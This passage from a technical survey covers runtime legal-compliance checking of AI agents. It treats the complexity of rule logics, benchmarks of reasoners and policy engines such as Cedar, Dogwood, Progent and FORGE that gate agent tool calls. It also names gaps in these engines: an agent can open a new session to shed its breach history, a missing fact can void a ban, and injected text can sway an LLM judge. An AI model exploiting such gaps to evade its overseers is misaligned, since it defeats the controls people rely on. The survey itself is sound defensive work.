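An encoding of a statute such as the GDPR has hundreds of norms, and a runtime check has to apply them while the agent waits. How long this takes depends partly on the task. The checker may have to judge one action, such as publishing the results, in a known situation, or a whole plan before the agent starts. Before it deploys an agent, a company may also want proof that every possible run of a process complies with the law.

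Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the input. In linear time, a rulebook twice as long takes about twice as long to evaluate. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the size, such as its square, and is usually manageable. For NP-complete problems, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. For co-NP-complete problems, a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but ruling out all counterexamples can take exponential time.

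### One action in a known situation

In the Pac-Man training described earlier, Neufeld only checks whether the norms forbid one move, which is much simpler than working out all the compliant moves. However, the rulebook also needs one rule for every ordered pair of actions to state that the agent can do only one thing at a time. An agent with 100 possible actions would need 9,900 of these, far more rules than most contracts have norms.

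The logic behind SPINdle can cope with long rulebooks. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, proved that an engine can compute every conclusion of a defeasible rulebook in linear time, provided the rules contain no variables. Governatori and colleagues based their linear-time algorithm for deontic rules, mentioned earlier, on Maher's. It works by deleting conditions. Take four rules from the licence:

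```
ban:         ⇒ O not-publish
approval:    approved ⇒ P publish
no-comment:  ⇒ O not-comment
comment:     P publish ⇒ P comment

approval > ban
comment > no-comment
```

Suppose the licensor has approved.

1. The engine deletes "approved" from the conditions of the second rule, because it is a fact.
2. That rule now has no conditions left, and it is stronger than the ban. The engine records that publishing is permitted.
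3. It deletes "P publish" from the conditions of the last rule, which also has none left. Commenting is therefore permitted.

If there is no approval, the engine deletes the whole second rule, because nothing can satisfy its condition, and then deletes the last rule for the same reason. An index lists the rules that mention each statement, so the engine never has to search for them. It deletes each condition at most once, so the total work is proportional to the length of the rulebook.

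Maher traces this speed to several features of the logic. Only rules with opposite conclusions compete, so the engine can identify in advance which rules to compare. The engine also does not check for circular reasoning, which is why it leaves some questions undecided. Maher expects a version with this check to take quadratic time.

Evaluation can still be slow even when its running time grows linearly. Maher's implementation first turns priorities and defeaters into ordinary rules. One step of this conversion replaces each rule with up to four new ones and adds two more for each priority. Maher reports that the conversion multiplies the running time by a large constant factor.

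The other logics have worse guarantees. In answer set programming (ASP), a rulebook can have several answer sets, and finding out whether a conclusion holds in all of them is at least as hard as any co-NP problem. Reiter's default logic is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, according to Maher, citing a 1992 analysis by Gottlob. At that level, even a correct guess is hard to check. A program could guess an extension that lacks the conclusion, but it would then have to test whether each default is consistent with that extension, and each test can take exponential time. Catala avoids these tests, as explained earlier.

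Batsakis and colleagues supply two of the entries in this comparison, those for argumentation and for the extended form of ASP:

| Logic, for rules without variables | Worst case for one conclusion |
|---|---|
| Defeasible logic, with or without deontic operators | linear |
| Structured argumentation | polynomial |
| Answer set programming | at least co-NP |
| Answer set programming with "or" and built-in priorities | second level |
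| Reiter's default logic | at least second level |

Ordinary legal rules rarely produce these worst cases. If an ASP program contains no "or" and its exceptions do not depend on each other in a circle, it has only one answer set, which the solver can compute without searching. The ASP encoding described earlier, which finds the least serious violation, requires a search. It has eight combinations of duty and conduct for one action and over a billion for ten, but the constraints let the solver skip most of them.

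### Whole plans and all possible runs

Checking a plan with a fixed order of steps is not much harder than checking its actions one by one. The checker predicts the situation after each step and applies the norms to it. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) describes each duty by a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. If the trigger occurs twice before the deadline, the checker needs to track only one of the two resulting periods. For a duty to do something once, it tracks the later period, because an act that fulfils the duty in that period also fulfils it for the earlier one. For a duty to maintain something, it tracks the earlier period, which includes the later one.

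This shortcut works only because their duties contain no variables. An agent that has published two reports without approval must remove both. Removing the second does not fulfil the duty to remove the first, so each report needs its own period.

The difficulty increases when a process has branches. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, proved that checking such processes is hard even if all duties are conditional duties with a deadline. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) found an easier case. If each trigger, requirement and deadline is a single statement or its negation, a program can prove in polynomial time that every run complies. With the 2021 results added, the picture is:

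| Duties | Does at least one run comply? | Does every run comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One duty that is always in force, single statements | polynomial | polynomial |
| One conditional duty, single statements | open in 2021 | polynomial |
| Several duties, single statements | NP-complete | polynomial |
| One or more duties with "and" and "or" | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

With several simple duties, finding one compliant run is harder than proving that all runs comply. A program can prove that all runs comply by taking the duties one at a time, because all runs satisfy the whole list exactly when they satisfy each duty on it. But it must consider the duties together to find a single compliant run, since a run that fulfils one duty may violate another.

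The proof for the bottom right entry uses a process with a series of yes/no choices. Suppose an agent's workflow has 30 of them, such as whether to encrypt a file or notify a customer, and one duty requires a complicated logical formula about the answers to hold throughout. The workflow has 2³⁰ possible runs, over a billion. Proving that all of them comply means proving that the formula is a tautology, which is a formula that is true whatever the answers are. Recognising tautologies is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

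All these results concern processes without loops, in which each task happens at most once. An agent built on a language model can retry a task or change its plan, and nobody has a complete diagram of what it might do. It is therefore unrealistic to prove in advance that all its runs comply. A runtime check only has to cover the steps the agent proposes.

A runtime check may still have to determine whether at least one run complies. Actions that are each lawful can lead to a situation where the agent must break some norm, as when it accepts a commission to evaluate the product before the licensor has approved publication. To prevent this, the checker would have to determine, before permitting each action, whether the agent could still continue in a compliant way. With several duties, that problem is NP-complete. Looking only a few steps ahead is a practical compromise, but it misses conflicts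 that arise later.

### Why a linear-time logic can still be slow

The linear-time results assume rules without variables, but encoders normally write rules with them:

```
licensee-of(X, Y), results(R)  ⇒  O not-publish(X, R)
```

Suppose a contract has the rule that a licensee X of a licensor Y must not publish results R. An engine for rules without variables needs a separate copy of this rule for each choice of X, Y and R. Making these copies is called grounding. If the facts mention 100 individuals (including people, companies and documents), a rule with three variables has 100 × 100 × 100 copies, or one million. A fourth variable would raise the number to 100 million. The engine's running time is linear in the length of the grounded rulebook, so even a contract of a few lines can take a long time to evaluate. The logic in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020), designed for large rulebooks,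 has the same limit, since reasoning takes linear time without variables but exponential time for arbitrary rules.

The number of priorities grows too. In one of Maher's examples, a rule about broken wings overrides the rule that birds fly. With two birds, Ethel and Tweety, the single priority becomes four. Two of them are useless, because Ethel's broken wing doesn't affect whether Tweety can fly, and vice versa. With 100 birds there would be 10,000 priorities, of which only 100 matter.

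Good grounding software creates only the copies whose conditions the facts could satisfy. If the facts record ten licensees, each with one licensor, and 20 sets of results, the rule above needs 200 copies instead of a million. If an agent asks to publish one report on behalf of one licensee, checking that action takes only one copy. But a checker that loads the company's whole database before each verdict loses this advantage.

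### Seven reasoners on the licence

Robaldo and co-authors encoded the licence's eight norms for seven reasoners. Clingo, DLV and DLV2 are ASP solvers, and SHACL is a language for checking and extending linked data. The other three, PROLEG, SPINdle and Arg2P, appeared earlier. Arg2P (short for Arg-tuProlog) builds a graph of arguments for and against each conclusion.

A program generated test cases in each reasoner's own format. Each case describes one situation, and the program randomly set whether each action took place, for instance whether the licensor approved or the licensee published. Using an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory, the researchers first increased the number of situations from 10 to 200 with the rulebook unchanged. They then kept ten situations and copied the rulebook up to 200 times, renaming the terms in each copy.

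| Reasoner | More situations | More rules, ten situations |
|---|---|---|
| DLV2 | fastest; under 0.06 seconds for 50 situations | slower than Clingo, DLV and SHACL |
| Clingo | faster than all but the other ASP solvers | fastest |
| DLV | faster than all but the other ASP solvers | faster than DLV2 |
| SHACL | slower than the ASP solvers | faster than DLV2 |
| SPINdle | slower than the ASP solvers, much faster than PROLEG | over 15 seconds for 200 copies |
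| PROLEG | much slower than SPINdle | over 15 seconds for 200 copies |
| Arg2P | over 30 minutes for 50 situations | not tested |

When the researchers increased both at once, DLV2 was again faster than the other two ASP solvers, while SHACL took over 24 seconds for 100 situations and 200 copies. They recommend DLV2 when there is much more data than law, as when a bank checks millions of transactions, and Clingo when the rules outnumber the facts. An agent's checker is closer to the second case because it applies a large rulebook to one action at a time.

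The ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the worst-case table. ASP has a poor worst-case guarantee but was the fastest, while SPINdle's logic can be evaluated in linear time and Arg2P belongs to a family with polynomial-time methods. Grounding probably explains part of SPINdle's result. SPINdle doesn't accept variables, so the test program had to write out the rules for every situation. With 200 copies and ten situations, SPINdle had to read 2,000 versions of each rule, and the measured time doesn't include writing them. SPINdle also slowed down abruptly at 100, 160 and 190 copies, which suggests a problem in the software, since nothing in the logic would cause such jumps.

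Arg2P took at least 30,000 times as long as DLV2 on the same 50 situations, mainly because it constructs the whole graph of arguments. Arg2P and PROLEG were the only two systems that explained their conclusions. An agent's checker does not need the explanation before it gives a verdict, so it could use a fast solver for the verdict and save the facts. A slower reasoner could then run later on the few cases a lawyer wants to examine, as long as somebody has tested that the two encodings agree.

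The copied rules make the second test easier than a test on real legislation would be. The two hundred copies contain 1,600 norms, but norms in different copies never conflict, and no norm refers to a term in another copy. In a statute, one definition may affect dozens of articles.

Robaldo has since run a test on 65 rules from chapter II of the GDPR: 26 regulative rules, 24 constitutive rules and 15 exceptions. Each randomly generated dataset had a 50% chance of including the facts that trigger any given rule. Robaldo's new reasoner, which labels overridden obligations as inactive, took an average of 1.9 to 2.0 seconds per dataset, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 seconds for the SHACL reasoner.

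Robaldo attributes the gain to superiority relations, which remove the need to put the rules in a fixed order. But the new reasoner also skips a software layer that SHACL requires and stores its data in a leaner form, and either change could save time under any logic. The experiment does not separate these causes. It also leaves out the ASP solvers, which were faster than SHACL in most earlier tests. Robaldo plans to build an ASP version next.

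### From a batch to a single action

The batch times include starting the solver and reading the rules, which happens once per batch, so dividing them by the number of situations does not give the time for a single verdict. For DLV2, this average is about a thousandth of a second. A checker that starts a new solver for every action repeats these steps each time, so one verdict could take nearly as long as the whole batch. If the checker keeps the solver running instead, a verdict could be much faster than the average.

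For Arg2P, the same division gives at least 36 seconds per situation. This probably overstates the delay for a single action, because the time needed to build a graph of arguments can grow much faster than the number of situations. Averages also don't show how long the slowest cases take, and those cases will delay an agent that waits for each verdict the most. None of the timings includes the time needed to turn a tool call into facts.

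Batsakis and colleagues come closer to measuring the time for a single verdict. They ran DLV, SPINdle and the online argumentation tool TOAST on the 96 rules of their drug-reporting example, and all three answered within two or three tenths of a second. That delay is acceptable before a payment or a publication, but over 200 tool calls in one task it adds up to between 40 seconds and a minute. AgenticRei's preliminary figure of under ten milliseconds per verdict would reduce the total to two seconds or less.

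### Ways to shorten the wait

A checker can do some of the reasoning when it loads the rules, because some facts, such as the licensor's identity and the governing law, rarely change. Maher's algorithm deletes every condition it has already settled, leaving a simplified rulebook. The checker can store this rulebook and add only the facts about each new action.

The algorithm also treats missing facts as settled. If the licensor has not approved publication when the rules are loaded, the algorithm deletes the rule about approval, and an approval that arrives the next day has no effect. The encoder must therefore mark the facts that may still change, and the checker must keep every rule that depends on them. The checker can safely store conclusions that follow from facts and strict rules alone as long as those facts remain true, because adding facts never removes such conclusions.

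If the rulebook is very small, the checker can compute every verdict in advance. Apart from time, the verdicts under the eight norms depend on four yes/no facts: whether the licensee has a licence, an approval and a commission, and whether the results are online. These facts give 16 possible situations, which makes 64 verdicts for the four actions of evaluating, publishing, commenting and removing. With 20 such facts there would be over a million situations for each action, so the method does not extend to a statute.

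For larger rulebooks, the checker can select only the relevant rules. If the agent wants to comment on the results, the engine needs the two norms on comments. One of them depends on permission to publish, so the engine also needs the three norms on publishing. It can leave out the other three, which cover evaluation and removal. The index that Governatori and colleagues use to find the rules for a statement makes this selection fast. Leaving out the other rules is also safe in defeasible logic, because a rule can affect a conclusion only by supporting it, opposing it, or helping to establish a condition of a rule that supports or opposes it.

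In ASP, a rule that seems irrelevant to a question can change the answer. Batsakis and colleagues gave DLV the trial described earlier, which has two conflicting pieces of evidence. The contradiction left DLV with no answer set, so it could not answer any question, even an unrelated one. A checker that selected only the rules for the unrelated question would get an answer where the full rulebook gives none. That answer may well be the sensible one, but the encoder should decide this deliberately and still report the contradiction.

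The checker can also keep its conclusions between actions and update only those that a new fact affects. For example, an approval changes the verdicts on publishing and commenting but not the verdict on evaluation. The engine must record which conclusions depend on which facts, and withdraw conclusions as well as add them. If it misses a dependency, it may continue to allow an action after the permission has ended. Support for updates may also slow the engine. Maher designed the conversion of priorities so that a change in the rulebook would not require starting again, and suggests that giving up this goal might make the engine faster. With a linear-time logic and a small selection of rules, a fresh run before each action is simpler and less prone to error.

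Finally, a compiler can turn the rules into ordinary program code, as Catala does. Compilation made Catala's calculation of the French family benefits about 300 times as fast, because the compiled code has no rules left to search or compare. This method would also suit a defeasible rulebook whose rules have no circular dependencies. Every amendment then requires a new compilation, and the compiler has to add code that records which norm produced each verdict, since an auditor can no longer read this from the rules. A company could compile the statutes, which change slowly, and leave the norms of individual contracts to an engine that reads them at runtime. The compiled code would then have to pass on both its conclusions and the norms behind them, so that priorities between a statute and a contract can be applied.

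## What the policy engines used on AI agents can express

Companies already check their agents' tool calls with policy engines, which are programs outside the agent that allow or refuse each requested action according to written rules. Most of these engines come from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may open which file. Access control rarely involves duties, and a refused request leaves nothing to repair. A legal check has to handle both duties and the repair of violations, so an encoder using one of these engines needs to know what its rules can express.

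### Cedar and Dogwood

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the best-documented engine in commercial use on agents. AWS opened its Cedar-based service for agents to all customers on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against the customer's rules.

A Cedar rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", specifies who, which action and which resource it covers, and can add conditions after "when" or "unless". Article 2 of the evaluation licence could look like this:

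```
permit (principal, action == Action::"publish", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"publish", resource)
unless { context.licensorApproved };
```

"Context" means the facts that arrive with the request. Cedar allows an action only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. A forbid rule therefore always overrides any permit rule, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. AWS has proved both properties with automated reasoning. But a separate permit rule for approved publications could never override the ban, so the exception has to go inside the ban.

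Cedar skips any rule that produces an error and lists the error in the diagnostics. In the example, if the software does not supply the fact "licensorApproved", the forbid rule produces an error, so Cedar skips it and the agent may publish. To prevent this, the rule's author must either have the rule first test whether the fact is present or have Cedar's validator look for such omissions.

Cedar evaluates each request on its own. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can also refer to the agent's earlier actions, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. One rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes rules for single-use approvals, spending limits and pauses between payments.

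A small difference in wording can change what such a rule allows. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. InfoQ notes that a rule that adds up completed transfers differs by a single word from one that adds up requested transfers. The first rule allows all three transfers because none has completed yet, while the second refuses the last one.

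Dogwood's history is too short to apply the licence. AWS's service checks at most the past 24 hours, so an approval from March can't permit a publication in June. The history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the engine fails to block an unapproved publication, an agent that controls the identifier can start a new session with no record of the breach. Changing a temporal rule also ends all open sessions. The encoder therefore has to store approvals and breaches elsewhere and pass them to the engine as facts.

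Dogwood also can't require an action. Rules about what must eventually happen are only on its roadmap, so it can block an unapproved publication but can't require one to be taken down. The automated analysis that AWS offers for plain Cedar doesn't work on rule sets that use the history.

### XACML and Rego

The other established policy languages are XACML, an OASIS standard, and Rego, the language of the engine Open Policy Agent. XACML can attach obligations to a verdict, although Joshi and colleagues write that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions. They acknowledge the obligations later in the same paper, but object that XACML addresses them to the enforcing software and doesn't track whether anyone fulfils them. XACML also lets policy authors choose how each set of policies settles conflicts, for example by letting denials or permissions prevail.

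They describe Open Policy Agent as settling conflicts by the order in which it loads packages of rules. But policy authors can also write priorities into the rules themselves, because Rego, its policy language, has negation and lets one rule use another's result. A Rego policy can output any data structure, including a list of duties, but other software must act on the list. An industry group's design guidelines recommend Open Policy Agent and Cedar for agents, though this is weaker evidence of use than AWS's running service.

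### Four research systems

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, go beyond allowing and refusing. Their rules consist of a trigger, a check and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This rule makes the agent ask the user before it sends money outside the family. Rules can also stop the agent, make the language model reconsider, or carry out a preset action, which could take down results that the agent published without approval. In tests on self-driving software, rules of this kind kept the vehicle within traffic law in all eight scenarios, including one that involved driving too fast in fog. AgentSpec has no priorities among its rules. It applies the responses of every rule whose conditions hold, so if one rule stops the agent and another makes it remove a post, the result may depend on which comes first.

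Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has allow and forbid rules for each tool. It checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the rules for each task and can propose changes during the task. A solver compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any change that adds one needs approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

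Progent's conditions test only the arguments of the tool call, which the agent fills in. A rule can't look up whether the licensor has approved, so the approval has to be entered as a change to the rules. Progent does have priorities, because an organisation can rank several policies by authority. A lower policy applies only if the higher ones neither allow nor forbid the call, so an "allow" in a higher policy prevails over a "forbid" in a lower one. This procedure guarantees that no lower policy can allow a call that a higher one forbids. It doesn't guarantee, as Shi and colleagues state, that lower policies can only narrow what the top policy allows, because a lower policy can allow a call that the top one doesn't mention.

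*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and gives each rule a weight learned from real or simulated behaviour. It scores the situation with and without the proposed action by raising e to the total weight of the rules satisfied in each case. The action passes if its score is high enough compared with the score for not acting.

The commissioned evaluator without approval violates Article 2 by publishing and Article 4 by not publishing. With the tolerance set to zero, ShieldAgent permits publication if Article 4 has at least as much weight as Article 2. The outcome would thus depend on the training data, although the contract leaves the conflict unresolved. Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent finds 90.1% of violated rules and raises false alarms in 4.8% of cases.

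FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, seems to be the later name of a system called PCAS. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language in which one rule can use the conclusions of another. This is enough for Article 3 of the licence, where permission to comment depends on permission to publish:

```
MayPublish(x) :- Approved(x).
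MayPublish(x) :- Commissioned(x).

Deny(a) :- Publish(a, x), not MayPublish(x).
Deny(a) :- Comment(a, x), not MayPublish(x).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and x is the evaluation. Adding a new ground for publishing takes one more line, and the ground then applies to comments automatically. Two grounds can apply at once without conflict, unlike in Catala. A denial always overrides a permission, as in Cedar, and the policy author chooses the closure rule.

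FORGE also records which messages and documents influenced each action. It can block an email that depends on both a secret file and an untrusted web page while allowing one that depends on either alone. For the licence, the same record could show whether an approval came from the licensor or from a page the agent read. The median check took less than a millisecond on a customer-service benchmark. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

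None of the four systems represents a duty that an agent owes and can fulfil later. Newer work still concentrates on permission. *Tether* (November 2026), a design written in the proof language Lean, tracks the system's state, but its rules also return "allow" or "deny".

### AgenticRei's payment example

AgenticRei does have duties, waivers and named priorities. Its most detailed example concerns a bank's payments agent. The original is in a Semantic Web language and much longer, but in substance the policy is:

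```
ban:       high-value payment   ⇒  F pay
approval:  treasury approved    ⇒  P pay, with a duty to file a report
exempt:    exempt customer      ⇒  waiver of the duty to file

approval > ban
exempt > duty to file
```

The Currency Transaction Report goes to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, within 15 days. Suppose the agent proposes a high-value payment that the treasury has approved.

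1. The software reduces the tool call to the payments agent, the action of paying and the transaction, which it labels as high-value. It keeps the approval only if the authority named in the policy issued it.
2. The engine finds that both the ban and the permission apply. The first priority makes the permission prevail.
3. The engine looks up the duty attached to the permission. If the customer is exempt, the second priority cancels the duty.
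4. The software lets the payment through and adds any remaining duty to the result that the agent receives. It also registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes.

The printed policy leads to these results:

| Payment | Treasury approval | Customer | Verdict | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | no | any | prohibit | none |
| High-value | yes | ordinary | permit | due |
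| High-value | yes | exempt | permit | waived |
| Small | no | any | default-deny | none |
| Small | yes | ordinary | permit | due |

The results in the last two rows are probably unintended. The only permission in the policy requires treasury approval, so the agent can't make even a small payment without it. The policy also requires a report for every approved payment, although Joshi and colleagues describe this duty as applying above a reporting threshold. Under US law, only cash transactions of more than $10,000 require the report, so most payments by a software agent would not need one.

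The policy also contains no permission to file a report, so the engine would refuse the filing it has just required unless it treats a duty as a permission. The 15 days appear only in a comment, so the tracking software must get the deadline from elsewhere. An encoder could correct all of this with a few more lines, but the example shows how easy it is to make mistakes even in a policy with one ban and one permission.

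AgenticRei works out most consequences when it loads the rules, so a query takes less than a millisecond. Communication between programs accounts for the rest of the ten milliseconds mentioned earlier. Each log entry identifies the version of the policy in force, which an auditor needs when the law has changed. But the log omits the values of the facts, so the auditor can't fully reproduce a verdict.

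The prototype only simulates credential checking, and its developers are still working on connections to commercial agent software. The agent itself has to carry out each duty, and it is an open question what should count as proof that it has done so.

AgenticRei returns duties together with permissions, which suits the duty to report a lawful payment. But the licence's duty to remove results arises from a publication that no rule permitted, so an encoder would have to write it as a separate obligation, and other software would have to detect the breach and start the lookup.

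### Exceptions written by hand

Joshi and colleagues argue that engines like Cedar can't express policies of this kind. For the verdict on a high-value payment, Cedar needs only one exception inside the ban:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when   { context.highValue }
unless { context has approvalIssuer &&
         context.approvalIssuer == "treasury-authority" };
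```

These rules give the same verdicts as the first three rows of the table above, and they name the trusted issuer, which Joshi and colleagues say such engines can't do within the policy. In Cedar, a ban can also cover a group of resources, and groups can contain other groups, so a ban on reading health data doesn't have to list every type of record, though Joshi and colleagues say it would. Somebody has to keep the groups up to date, as with AgenticRei's hierarchy of data types.

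Software around Cedar could even handle the duty to report, because Cedar returns the names of the rules that decided each request. A policy author could write one permit rule for exempt customers and another for everyone else, and the software could attach the duty whenever the second rule decides. Cedar itself would still not represent duties, so a waiver would be just another condition.

Cedar's log is less informative, however, because when Cedar allows an action, it names only the permit rules that applied. An auditor reviewing an approved high-value payment would not see that a ban covered it or why the ban did not block it. AgenticRei uses a named priority to decide between the two rules, and a higher authority can also control that priority.

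The larger difference appears as exceptions multiply. Suppose a rulebook has five bans on publishing and four permissions, each permission has three conditions, and each prevails over every ban:

| | Exceptions inside the bans | Priority list |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions copied into bans | 60 | 0 |
| Priorities | 0 | 20 |
| Rules to edit if one permission gains a condition | 6 | 1 |
| Existing rules to edit for a fifth permission | 5 | 0 |

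Each of the five bans contains four permissions, and each permission has three conditions, for a total of 60 conditions. If the author misses one of the six edits, the copies no longer match, and the agent may publish under an exception that no longer exists.

In Rego and Datalog, a policy writer can define each permission once and refer to it by name. Each of the five bans then needs four references, or 20 in total, the same as the number of priorities. Adding a condition takes only one edit, but adding a fifth permission still means changing all five bans. Joshi and colleagues' claim therefore holds for duties in Cedar. For exceptions, the difference is in maintenance, and named conditions remove most of it.

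### The engines compared

In the table below, "by hand" means that the author has to write the feature into the conditions of individual rules. A permission is "testable" if other rules can use it as a condition.

| Engine | Exceptions | Priorities | Repair duties | Strong permission | Deadlines | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | by hand | one method per policy set | duties attached to verdicts | granted | by hand | separate policy sets |
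| Rego | by hand | by hand | only as output data | testable | by hand | separate packages |
| Cedar | by hand | bans prevail | no | granted | by hand | by hand |
| Dogwood | by hand | bans prevail | no | granted | looks back only | by hand |
| AgentSpec | by hand | no | preset actions | no | by hand | by hand |
| Progent | ranked policies | ranked policies | no | granted | no | no |
| ShieldAgent | learned weights | learned weights | no | no | order of steps | by hand |
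| FORGE | by hand | denials prevail | no | testable | by hand | by hand |
| AgenticRei | priority list | named pairs | duties attached to permissions | granted | tracked outside the rules | by hand |

A deadline rule written by hand usually checks the current time. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* has rules of this kind in plain Cedar. They can block a late action but can't detect that a required action never happened. None of the engines has rules for choosing the applicable law. A company can run a separate rulebook for each country and combine the results, but other software must decide which rulebooks apply.

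No engine in the table can both represent a duty that repairs a violation and keep the violation on record. AgentSpec comes closest to causing a repair, and AgenticRei to tracking a duty, so a legal check would need parts of both.

### A language model as the judge

A language model could instead read the law and judge each action directly, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems to do. It could decide whether a statute's vague words apply to the action, which every engine in the table leaves to whoever supplies the facts.

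Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea in their 2025 study of Japanese data transfers, mentioned earlier. They gave 200 proposed uses of personal data to GPT-3.5. A single model judged 51% correctly. A team of four, with separate roles for the law, the business context, the risks and the final decision, reached 72% but took 9.3 seconds per case instead of 1.4. Most of the gain came from clearly lawful cases, where accuracy rose from 16% to 90%. On the 100 cases that involved consent or were ambiguous, the team was right 49 times, about what random guessing would achieve. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

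Direct tests of how well current models judge legality are hard to find. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns company rules. Palumbo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a full written policy and had them act as customer-service agents. The models completed 74.7% of airline tasks and 86.3% of retail tasks correctly. When FORGE also enforced the policy and gave the models the reason for each blocked tool call, the figures rose to 81.5% and 87.4%.

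*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a larger effect for the system under its earlier name, with compliance rising from 48% to 93%. It also reports no violations under enforcement, so the compliance figure probably depends on more than violations. Both results concern agents that must follow rules while pursuing a task. A separate model that only judges might do better, and newer models probably would too.

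Even a more accurate model judge can vary in its verdicts, and its explanations may be rationalisations, as noted at the start. Text in a document the agent has read may also manipulate the judge.

Commercial engines have started to combine the two approaches. AWS's service has let customers use automated content checks in their rules since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). For example, a rule can refuse a transfer if a check finds an account number in the message. FORGE can call classifiers in a similar way.

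For the licence, a model could judge whether a link with a thumbs-up counts as a comment on the evaluation, and the engine would then apply Article 3. The model could still be wrong, but its answer would be a single fact in the log that a lawyer can correct. A model could also review actions that the engine has permitted and refer suspicious ones to a human. If the reviewing model can't overturn a refusal, an attacker who manipulates it can't get permission for anything the rules forbid.
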